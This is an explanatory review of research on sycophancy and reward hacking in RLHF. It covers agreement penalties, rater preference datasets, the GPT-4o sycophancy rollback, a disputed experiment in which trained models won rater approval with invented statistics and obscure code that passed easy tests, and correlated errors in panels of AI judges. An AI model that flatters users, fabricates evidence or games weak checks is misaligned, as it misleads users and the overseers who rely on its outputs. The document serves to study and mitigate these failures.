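The measured gaps may also partly reflect style. The instruction to support the user told the model not to admit that the user could be wrong, which probably made the agreeing answers sound more certain. Fein and colleagues found that reward models give lower scores to hedged answers. Shapira and colleagues also did not control for length or emotional tone. Some of the prompts were poor tests of sycophancy, such as one that asked for the model's favourite colour, which has no right answer.

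### A penalty for agreeing

If the reward favours agreement, a developer can subtract the excess. On prompts where the user is wrong, Shapira and colleagues replace the reward with

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,A(x,y), \qquad \lambda = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the running example $\lambda$ is 1, which cancels the lead exactly and keeps agreement at 30%. Of all the policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty stays closest to the result of ordinary training, so it preserves as much as possible of what training achieves elsewhere. The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy already in the starting model. The researchers derived the penalty but did not train a model with it. They point to earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

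The penalty depends on a detector for $A$, and a program can detect headings more reliably than agreement. A user may only imply a belief, and an answer may endorse it by leaving something out. Suppose the detector misses a fifth of the agreeing answers, so that 6 of the 30 percentage points escape the penalty. At strength 2, agreement would then rise to 49%, and the detector would miss nearly two-thirds of it. That is better than the 76% without a penalty, but training would have replaced open agreement with agreement that is harder to see.

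The formula also requires someone to know when the user is wrong. A developer who penalised agreement on every prompt would discourage the model from confirming true beliefs. Fein and colleagues found this side effect when they removed the agreement direction from reward models.

### Three datasets, three preferences

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined how strongly raters favour agreement in the data that developers use. The study compared HH-RLHF with votes from Chatbot Arena and with Community Alignment, a newer dataset from five countries. An AI judge placed each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation of the user's claims. The judge also assessed whether each claim was valid, so the researchers could separate deserved agreement from sycophancy.

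The main measure is the percentage of pairs in which the more agreeable answer was preferred, minus the percentage in which the less agreeable one was. The last two columns of the table give the same kind of difference, in percentage points, for cases where agreement was inappropriate and for users' invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap in inappropriate agreement | Gap on invalid moral claims |
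|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 | −2.3 |

Ties account for the difference between HH-RLHF and the Arena. When one answer was more agreeable than the other, people chose it 59% of the time in both datasets, compared with just over 52% in Community Alignment.

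Much of this preference was reasonable because it favored answers that confirmed valid factual claims. On such claims, the gap was more than 14 points in both HH-RLHF and the Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that people teach models to flatter them.

Reasonable votes can still produce a sycophantic reward model if the model detects agreement more easily than false claims. Suppose users are right in 80 of 100 prompts, and raters choose the agreeing answer 90% of the time when the user is right and 40% when the user is wrong. Overall, they choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time. A reward model that can detect agreement but not error would fit these votes best by scoring the agreeing answer 1.4 higher on every prompt, including those where most raters preferred the correction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the same possibility, but they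 did not train a reward model on any of the datasets to test it.

The large contrast on invalid moral claims comes from small slices of the data. The researchers reported any slice with more than 100 comparisons. With only 100, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way, so +23.4 would still be clearly positive, but −2.3 would be indistinguishable from zero. Arena voters also didn't favour agreement with every mistake. When the user had made an invalid claim but seemed open to correction, the gap was −3.5 in the Arena and +4.1 in Community Alignment.

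The gaps also depend on the AI judge. Two other judges found gaps in the same direction in every dataset, and Community Alignment's was always the smallest. But the judges often disagreed about which answer in a pair agreed more with the user. If these disagreements are mostly random errors, they shrink the measured gaps, and the raters' real preferences are somewhat stronger than the table shows.

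In a second experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues did train a model, using an AI judge's scores instead of human votes. They had Claude Opus write marking instructions for values such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. Some instructions equated the value with agreement. For example, those for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B to show more of the value and another to show its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained towards the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for those trained towards the opposites. The difference had grown steadily from 0.3 percentage points at step 10.

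This supports at least the first half of the third claim for agreement, since optimising against a signal that favours agreement produced more of it. The effect was small, though, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment had no human raters, so it didn't test whether more agreement would make people miss more errors.

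### Who wrote the question

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement because many of them are rating answers to their own questions. A person who states a misconception normally believes it, so an answer that agrees looks correct to them, while a stranger may recognise the mistake. The researchers therefore conjecture that models trained on people's ratings of answers to their own prompts will be more sycophantic than models trained on strangers' ratings.

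Suppose that people who hold a certain misconception choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and people who don't hold it choose it 30% of the time. If the people who voiced the misconception do the rating, the agreeing answer wins 80% of votes. If strangers do the rating, it wins 40% when a fifth of them share the misconception and 65% when 70% do. Independent raters would therefore help more with unusual mistakes than with popular ones. They can also be persuaded by false answers: Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers sometimes preferred a persuasive falsehood to a correction, even though someone else had supplied the question.

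At first sight the three datasets seem to support the conjecture. Arena visitors vote on answers to their own questions, and they strongly favoured agreement on invalid moral claims. Paid annotators produced Community Alignment, and they did not. But the datasets don't divide neatly into authors and strangers:

- In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers wrote their own messages and then chose between two answers, as *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes. Their instructions included the reminder that "lying isn't helpful".
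- In Community Alignment, annotators responded to some preset opening prompts, but they wrote the other openings and every later message themselves, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025).

All three datasets contain ratings by the people who wrote the prompts. HH-RLHF had a far smaller gap on invalid moral claims than the Arena, even though prompt writers did the rating in both.

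Much else differed between the datasets. Community Alignment's annotators chose among four answers instead of two. For the opening message, one model wrote three of the four together and was instructed to represent diverse values. The annotators were paid by the hour, received training and had to pass attention checks. They also explained 44% of their choices in writing. A similar requirement may have made Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters more critical of padding.

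The conversations also differed. Claims about the users themselves appeared in 37% of the Community Alignment examples and about 10% of the Arena's, and the Arena had the largest share of users who seemed closed to disagreement. The preference for validation was stronger in those users' conversations. Language is a less likely explanation, because Community Alignment's gap stayed near zero (+0.7) when Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked only at its English conversations. Working conditions could also matter. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that stressful conditions may push many raters' choices in the same direction, whether or not an answer agrees with the user, but it offers no data.

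A direct test would keep the answers the same and change only the rater. Each participant would write some questions, then rate answers to their own questions and to a stranger's without knowing which answers were correct. If the people who wrote the questions chose false answers that agreed with them more often than strangers did, reward models trained separately on the two sets of ratings would show whether the difference survives training. Starting with Community Alignment would be cheaper, because the same annotators rated answers to both preset prompts and their own. At least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts, which would also help researchers estimate the odds in $B$. But the preset prompts cover different subjects from the ones annotators wrote, so researchers would need to match the prompts carefully.

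### The GPT-4o rollback

ChatGPT users also rate the answers to their own messages by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that it had trained using these clicks as an additional reward. The company finished the release on Friday, April 25, concluded by Sunday that the model was too eager to please, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback and called the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

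OpenAI gave a fuller account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It wrote that, besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had combined several changes, including the new feedback signal, fresher data and adjustments to how the model used memories of earlier chats. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

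The theory of reward gaps shows how that could happen. Suppose agreeing answers score 0.5 lower than corrections on the main reward, but 1 higher on the reward from users' clicks. If the main reward has a weight of 80% and the clicks 20%, the combined gap is −0.2, and weak optimisation reduces agreement. With weights of 60% and 40%, the gap is +0.1 and agreement increases, although neither signal has become more biased. How much the clicks contributed in this episode is unknown, because OpenAI has not published the weights or reported tests that removed one change at a time, and it described its explanation as an early assessment.

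OpenAI also said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. Later experiments that involved no retraining make this plausible. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question designed to invite sycophancy, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 percentage points on average. The profiles were synthetic and unusually explicit, so the effect in ordinary use is probably smaller.

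OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the sycophantic model. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of those that governed releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback used in training. If users' liking for agreement had biased the reward, it would have biased the trial in the same direction, so the trial was unlikely to reveal the problem. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who were not judging replies to their own everyday concerns, felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

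## Does training for approval make raters worse? A disputed experiment

OpenAI's trial showed that users liked the new GPT-4o, but it had no gold label, so it couldn't test the last part of the third claim, that users would also miss more errors. Testing this requires people to judge a model's answers from before and after training, and a record of which answers are right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, and their raters approved far more wrong answers after the model's training. A later re-examination changes what this result means, because it found that in one of the two tasks the model had rarely had enough information to answer correctly.

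### The experiment

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. Each question had two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model picked one and argued for it. The gold label came from three to five people who answered without a time limit. In the second task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a puzzle from the APPS collection. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the puzzle's tests, and puzzles had 34 tests on average.

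Wen and colleagues used two small models, Llama 2 7B for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for the programs. Both first learned to imitate good examples. Reinforcement learning then trained them against one of three reward signals:

- a task-specific reward model for the questions, which had learned from people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments
- a general reward model for the questions, which had learned from Chatbot Arena votes
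- a fixed rule for the programs, which gave a reward if a program passed the two easiest tests.

The researchers based the rule on how people check programs. In a pilot, raters wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's verdicts correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and more strongly than true correctness did (0.49). The rule was in effect a deliberately built shared cue, because checking whether a program passes an easy test takes little effort, and passing doesn't guarantee that the program always works.

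Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers to the questions, with three minutes per answer and the passage on the screen. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, with ten minutes per program, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. No rater saw the same question twice or knew whether an answer came from before or after training. A higher error rate therefore means the answers had become harder to judge, not that the raters had lost skill.

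| Reward signal | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The paper's headline increases in false approvals, 24.1% for questions and 18.3% for programs, are in percentage points. In relative terms, raters approved about 60% more of the wrong answers in both tasks. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The sampling plan implies about 100 such questions for each reward signal. If each answer received one verdict, the margin of error on each increase is about 13 points either way, so there was clearly an increase, but its size is uncertain.

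The models' true accuracy barely changed. With the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which reproduces the figures. We can therefore estimate how the extra approvals were split between right and wrong answers. Each additional wrong answer approved adds a rater error, and each additional right answer approved removes one. With the general reward model, approvals rose by 9.4 points and errors by 7.4. If accuracy had stayed exactly the same, wrong answers would account for 8.4 points of the rise in approvals and right answers for 1.0. For the programs, nearly all of the extra approvals went to wrong ones. With the task-specific reward model, raters approved fewer right answers than before.

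Steyvers and colleagues found that confident wording made people more lenient towards right and wrong answers alike. In this experiment, training had the same effect but also made the two harder to tell apart.

### How wrong answers won approval

Wen and colleagues compared the models' answers with the reasons raters gave. The question-answering model invented evidence even before training, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, the invented evidence was more convincing. For a question about open-access publishing, the trained model supported the wrong option with made-up economic statistics, and a rater gave those statistics as a reason for agreeing. The trained model also contradicted itself less. Before training, it might start by defending one option and end by defending the other, which made its argument easy to reject.

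After training, the programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Raters who couldn't follow a program had to rely on their own tests. Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five that a rater wrote. In one pair, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's got past the rater. Raters didn't put less effort into the trained model's programs, and spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540). They were misled by success on easy tests rather than by ease of reading, since the obscure code left them little else to go on.

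The researchers also trained models with true correctness as the reward, to test whether reinforcement learning itself caused the rise in false approvals. Accuracy rose, and false approvals increased much less than under the flawed rewards. In the reading task, the explanations were often unconvincing, and raters tended to choose "not sure". Most of the increase in the main experiment therefore seems to come from the flawed rewards.

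### What the models could not see

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious problems in the code for the reading task. During training, the policy saw only the first 482 tokens of each story, about a tenth of the average length. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions, it judged in about 86–88% of cases that the shortened one no longer contained enough information to identify the right option.

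The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but none of the story. The policy usually had to guess, and the reward model had no way to penalise a wrong guess.

When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the original training, reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original paper. Each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that the original team had released already answered B in 88.5% of cases. Llama 2 can process at most 4,096 tokens, so some shortening of the text was unavoidable, but the training used only about an eighth of that limit.

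A reward model that doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones can still reward persuasive arguments. Suppose that half of a model's answers are right and that half, independently, include a persuasive argument. If persuasive arguments score one unit higher and $\beta$ is 0.25, training raises the share of answers that include one from 50% to 98%, while accuracy stays at 50%. If raters approve 70% of wrong answers with persuasive arguments and 25% of other wrong answers, the share of wrong answers they approve rises from 47.5% to 69%. These numbers are invented to resemble the increase that Wen and colleagues measured with the general reward model, but they show that a reward model's failure to distinguish right from wrong answers is enough to produce an effect of that size.

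The programming task had a milder version of the problem. Training cut off about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have favoured dense code, which could partly explain why the programs became harder to read.

### What the re-run isolates

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training on the reading task with the general reward model, with three main changes. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, and rewrote the instructions. The new instructions told the policy to reason before choosing an option and the reward model to weigh the evidence for the answer. Accuracy rose with reward from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

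A further run kept the new model and instructions but shortened the policy's stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance. These two runs differed only in access to the stories, so nearly all of the gain in accuracy depended on that access. The comparison doesn't show whether the policy's access or the reward model's mattered more.

The comparison also doesn't explain why accuracy fell in the original training. The fall disappeared even in the run without full stories, so the change must be due to the new model, the new instructions or chance. Chandna and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the model and the instructions separately, but their summary attributes the original pattern entirely to the missing information, which this run doesn't support.

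Another difficulty is how the re-run identified *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without doing better at what the score is meant to measure. It counted a result as reward hacking only if reward rose and accuracy fell. Wen and colleagues' main finding doesn't depend on a fall in accuracy, because raters can approve more wrong answers while accuracy stays level, as it nearly did in the original experiment. A model stuck at chance could show no reward hacking by this criterion and still have learned to defend its wrong answers more persuasively. Settling the matter would require human raters, and the re-run had none.

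The successful run leaves a similar gap, because nobody measured how convincing its wrong answers were, which still made up 28% of the total. If the false approval rate rose as it did in the original experiment, from 46.7% to 70.2%, wrong answers that raters approved would still fall from about 24% of all answers to about 20%, because fewer answers would be wrong. Good training could therefore make the remaining errors harder to catch while reducing the number that raters approve.

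The re-run also left out the task-specific reward model. For the programming task, Chandna and colleagues measured how much text the training had cut off and tested the released starting model, but did not repeat the training. Their computing budget was tight, and each run on the full stories took eight data-centre processors about three days.

### Was the missing information realistic?

The original team replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They had not told the models to deceive anyone or rewarded deception directly. They also argued that common training software shortens long inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. They meant the reward model without the story to represent people who have too little time to check a long source.

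The last argument is somewhat persuasive. A passage of 5,000 tokens is about 3,750 words, which takes around 15 minutes to read, and the raters had three minutes. But a rater with the passage on the screen can search it for a quotation, while the reward model could not detect even an invented one. The task-specific reward model had learned from people who also lacked the full story, but Chandna and colleagues point out that those people had other help, including a tool that showed which quotations were genuine.

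The limits on human raters also don't explain why the policy received a shortened story. A hurried judge may reward a bluff, but a model that has read the whole story can also earn approval by answering correctly. The training withheld most of the story, so the policy couldn't do this on most questions.

Wen and colleagues described their training as a standard pipeline and did not discuss either restriction. An appendix lists the inputs to the reward models and to the policy, but mentions the story in neither list. The policy did see part of the story, so a reader could not have worked out that the reward models saw none of it. *The Policy Cliff* is one paper that cites the experiment as compelling evidence that RLHF can push a model into persuasive but unsound argument.

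### What survives

The re-examination doesn't undermine the human measurements. People did approve more errors after training optimised answers against a reward that couldn't detect those errors. But the reading task provides little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary RLHF, where a developer would normally give both models the document that a question is about.

The same situation could arise without a coding mistake. If an answer depends on an obscure fact or an experiment that nobody has run, a reward model may be unable to assess its correctness, however much text it receives. It can then reward only how convincing the answer looks. Wen and colleagues' result is a reasonable warning about such cases, though the policy may have information that the reward model lacks, and the size of the effect could be quite different.

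The shortened inputs did less damage to the programming result, because most of the puzzle descriptions were complete and the reward came from running real tests. The re-examiners said they would be somewhat surprised if the shortened inputs explained most of that effect. But the result comes from only ten raters. Nine made more errors after training, and the increase was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The two-test rule was also much weaker than it had to be, since a developer with all 34 tests could use them all.

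### Other measurements of people before and after training

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues also measured how well people judged a model's answers as training progressed (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). Raters had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution to a school mathematics problem was correct. When the training rewarded only correct final answers, raters became slower and less accurate, because the solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. Training can therefore make errors harder to catch even if it never rewards approval.

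The researchers then trained the model against a smaller AI verifier, which they retrained in each round. They rewarded the model in one role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the other for incorrect solutions that convinced it. Over successive rounds, people judged the first kind of solution more accurately and the second kind less accurately. Solutions that fooled the small model therefore also tended to fool people, as we would expect if both relied on the same cues.

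Another version, closer to ordinary RLHF, rewarded only the verifier's score, whether or not the solution was right. The raters' accuracy did not change significantly from round to round. This is only weak evidence against the last part of the third claim because it came from a pilot study with design flaws, as did the result for deliberately wrong solutions.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied shopping advice, where buyers later find out whether the advice was good. They had 200 people question a chatbot about products whose features only the chatbot could see. One chatbot was trained on ratings that an AI judge gave right after a conversation, and the other on ratings that an AI judge gave after a simulated outcome.

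At first, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After they learned whether their purchases met their requirements, the first chatbot's average rating fell to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second.

The human study had no untrained chatbot, so it can't show that training on immediate ratings made people's judgements worse. But when people couldn't check the facts, their immediate ratings failed to separate a misleading adviser from a much better one. The reward model without the story failed in much the same way. In simulations that followed the training itself, users played by AI became more satisfied while the true value of their choices fell. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF increased both evaluators' satisfaction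 and several kinds of misleading language, such as unverified claims, but it counted the misleading language, not the errors that people missed.

Two studies of political persuasion reached different results on whether optimising for people's reactions carries over to new people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With open-weight models, this moved participants' opinions 2.32 points further on a 100-point scale. Across the study, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

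Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, first trained a model to imitate persuasive arguments and then trained it on pairs of more and less persuasive ones. In an experiment with 835 people, the first stage made the model more persuasive, but the second added almost nothing (0.03 of a standard deviation). Training a model on what persuaded one group therefore doesn't always make it more persuasive to another. Both studies measured changes of opinion, and people can change their minds for good reasons, so neither shows whether participants became worse at noticing errors.

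## Adding more judges when the judges share an error

The reward model in Wen and colleagues' reading task could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and training against it made answers more convincing but no more accurate. Averaging scores from several judges can keep one judge's errors from determining the result, but it helps less when the judges are wrong about the same answers.

### What averaging removes

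Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse panels of AI judges and reward models that give numerical scores. In the simplest version of their model, each score is the answer's true quality plus an error, and judge $j$'s error has two parts:

$$e_j = c + u_j$$

All judges share $c$, the common-mode error, while $u_j$ is private to judge $j$. A liking for confident wording that every judge has belongs in $c$. One judge's misreading of a date belongs in $u_j$. When a developer averages the scores of $J$ judges, the private parts partly cancel and the shared part stays:

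$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

The correlation $\rho$ between two judges' errors is the shared part's fraction of each judge's error variance. A panel of $J$ equally error-prone judges is then as reliable as a smaller number of independent ones:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

This *effective number of judges* comes from survey statistics. With a correlation of 0.5, nine judges count as 1.8 independent judges and a hundred count as 1.98. The limit is $1/\rho$, so no panel with that correlation can count as more than 2. Reducing the correlation helps more than adding judges, since nine judges with a correlation of 0.2 count as 3.5.

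### How similar language models' mistakes are

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349, on multiple-choice questions that both models in the pair got wrong. On the smaller leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong option at random. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

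Some of this overlap is expected, because a few wrong options are more tempting than the rest, so even unrelated models would agree more often than by chance. But models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The pattern for accurate models may partly reflect the questions, because those that strong models still miss probably include many with a misleading option or an error in the answer key. In an unexpected match reported by Kim and colleagues, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two.

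Kim and colleagues then used each company's most accurate model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key. Such a judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever the judge has made the same mistake. The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge marks a right answer as wrong when its own answer is wrong.

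In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had been labeled by 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to an estimated 2.18 independent judges. Their majority verdict was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them.

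Rewording the instructions barely changed the correlation, and asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. On RewardBench, where the task is to pick the better of two AI answers, the nine models were equivalent to two independent judges. The panel was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for its best member.

These models are no longer the strongest available, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern in October. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one.

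### Searching for answers that the whole panel overrates

Shared errors matter more when a system searches for high scores. In best-of-N, the winning answer tends to be one that the panel overrates, and more candidates give more chances of a large overestimate. Afrin and Shihab prove an upper limit on how far the panel overstates the winner's quality on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{panel score} - \text{true quality}] \;\le\; \sqrt{2v\ln N}$$

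Here $v$ is the variance of the panel's average error, and the proof assumes that extreme errors are no more common than under a bell curve. The table gives the limit for 16 candidates when each judge's error has a variance of 1.

| Panel | Effective number of judges | Limit on overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 2.35 |
| Nine judges, correlation 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.76 |
| A hundred judges, correlation 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.67 |
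| Nine independent judges | 9 | 0.78 |

The typical overstatement is smaller than the limit. If true quality varies as much as one judge's errors and both follow bell curves, the average overstatement is about 0.79 for the nine correlated judges and 0.19 for the nine independent ones. Independence therefore helps more in this case than the limits suggest. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, which covered 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and number of candidates, the overstatement never exceeded 56% of the limit.

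The formula leaves out any leniency that applies equally to every answer to a question, because it doesn't affect which answer wins. The proof assumes that the spread of the judges' errors stays the same during the search. A policy trained against the panel may move towards unusual answers on which the judges' errors are larger, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

### Why agreement among judges proves little

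A developer might try to find unreliable scores by looking for answers on which the judges disagree. But a shared error moves every score by the same amount and leaves the differences between them unchanged. In the simple model, the expected variance of the scores around the panel's average is

$$\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

which doesn't depend on $c$ at all.

In a hypothetical panel of nine judges, panel A, each judge has an error variance of 1, of which 0.9 is shared. In panel B, also of nine, each judge has an error variance of 0.1, all of it private. The expected disagreement is 0.089 in both panels, but the variance of the average error is 0.911 in panel A and 0.011 in panel B. A developer who judged the panels by their disagreement would therefore rate them equally, even though panel A is very bad and panel B is very good.

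No analysis of the scores alone can separate an answer's quality from an error that all the judges share. If every judge gives a confident answer two points more than a tentative one, the confident answer may be two points better, or the answers may be equally good and every judge may have added two points for tone. The scores are identical in both cases, however many judges there are. More generally, Afrin and Shihab prove that for any set of scores, one can raise an answer's supposed quality, lower every judge's supposed error by the same amount, and fit the scores equally well. To tell quality from shared error, a developer needs outside evidence or an assumption about how the errors arise.

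### How two outside anchors can measure the shared error

Outside evidence can come from an *anchor*, a measure of quality made independently of the panel, such as an automatic check or an expert's verdict. Anchors have errors too. If a developer subtracts the anchor's score from each judge's score, the anchor's error, $\eta$, becomes part of every judge's apparent error. It looks exactly like an error the judges share, so the panel seems worse than it is.

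Two anchors can fix this if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. The developer calculates the panel's apparent error against each anchor and takes the covariance of the two results:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar e - \eta_1,\; \bar e - \eta_2) = \mathrm{Var}(\bar e)$$

The panel's error appears in both results, but each anchor's error appears in only one, so it drops out of the estimate. In a simulation where the true variance of the panel's error was 0.625, the estimate was 1.626 with one anchor whose error variance was 1, and 0.623 with two such anchors.

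The method fails if an anchor follows the same cue as the judges. For the nine judges with a correlation of 0.5, the true variance of the average error is 0.556, of which 0.5 is shared. If one anchor has the shared error at full strength, that error cancels when the developer subtracts the anchor's score, and the estimate falls to 0.056 even if the other anchor is perfect. At half strength, the estimate is 0.306. An anchor with random errors can still be useful, but one whose scores favor confident wording as much as the judges' scores do will make the estimate greatly understate the panel's error.

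### Tests on real reward models

Afrin and Shihab also examined small panels of real reward models. Four models from three families counted as only about 1.5 judges. With 32 candidates, using all four instead of one reduced the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one answer-writing model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. The quality lost by not choosing the best candidate fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

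These comparisons used only one panel of four, so the improvement may be due to the particular models added. They also used another reward model's scores as the measure of true quality. That model's random errors would make the panel's errors look more alike than they are, while any errors it shared with the panel would make them look less alike.

A second test used school mathematics problems, with solutions marked correct or incorrect by an exact check of the final answer. The researchers tried all 31 panels that can be made from five reward models, using the same 32 candidate solutions to each problem. On 120 test problems, the panel of five chose a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single model (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points). None of the other ways of combining the scores, including taking the lowest score and giving correlated judges less weight, reliably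 beat the plain average.

The gain from averaging was small compared with what the panel missed. The panel chose a correct solution for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one correct solution among the candidates. The model that wrote the solutions had only 360 million parameters and was rarely right, so the results may differ for stronger models.

The two-anchor method has worked only in simulation so far. The researchers compared two reward models from different families as possible anchors, and the models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended requests. Two good measures of quality should not be negatively correlated, so at least one was a poor anchor for open-ended requests, which most need human judgement. With the 80 pairs of answers available, a guarantee based on two anchors was too loose to be useful. The researchers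 estimate that a useful guarantee would require about 100,000 pairs.

A separate pilot trained models on the prompts that caused the most disagreement among the judges. Over three runs, an outside judge scored these models 0.023 higher than models trained on random prompts, but the interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069, which is too wide to tell whether the method helps.

### Shared mistakes among people

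A human rater seems like a natural reference point for a panel of models. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether people who work separately make unrelated mistakes. They had 27 students at two universities write the same missile-defence program without discussing it, then ran every program on a million random tests.

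Of the 27 programs, 23 passed more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. Students at different universities made the same mistakes. Four programs, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. About half of all the faults occurred in more than one program.

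*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more failed together on 429 tests, compared with 115 expected. Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but most of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed more than 10,000 tests. Without that program, the average for single programs would have been about 173. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, and voting can't remove a mistake that two of the three programs make.

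Eckhardt and Lee showed that voting can make results worse. If more than half of all possible versions fail on some input, a larger panel is more likely to have a wrong majority there. The same applies to raters. If raters each miss 60% of confidently worded errors and 20% of tentatively worded ones, and are otherwise independent, a majority of nine misses 73% of the confident errors and 2% of the tentative ones.

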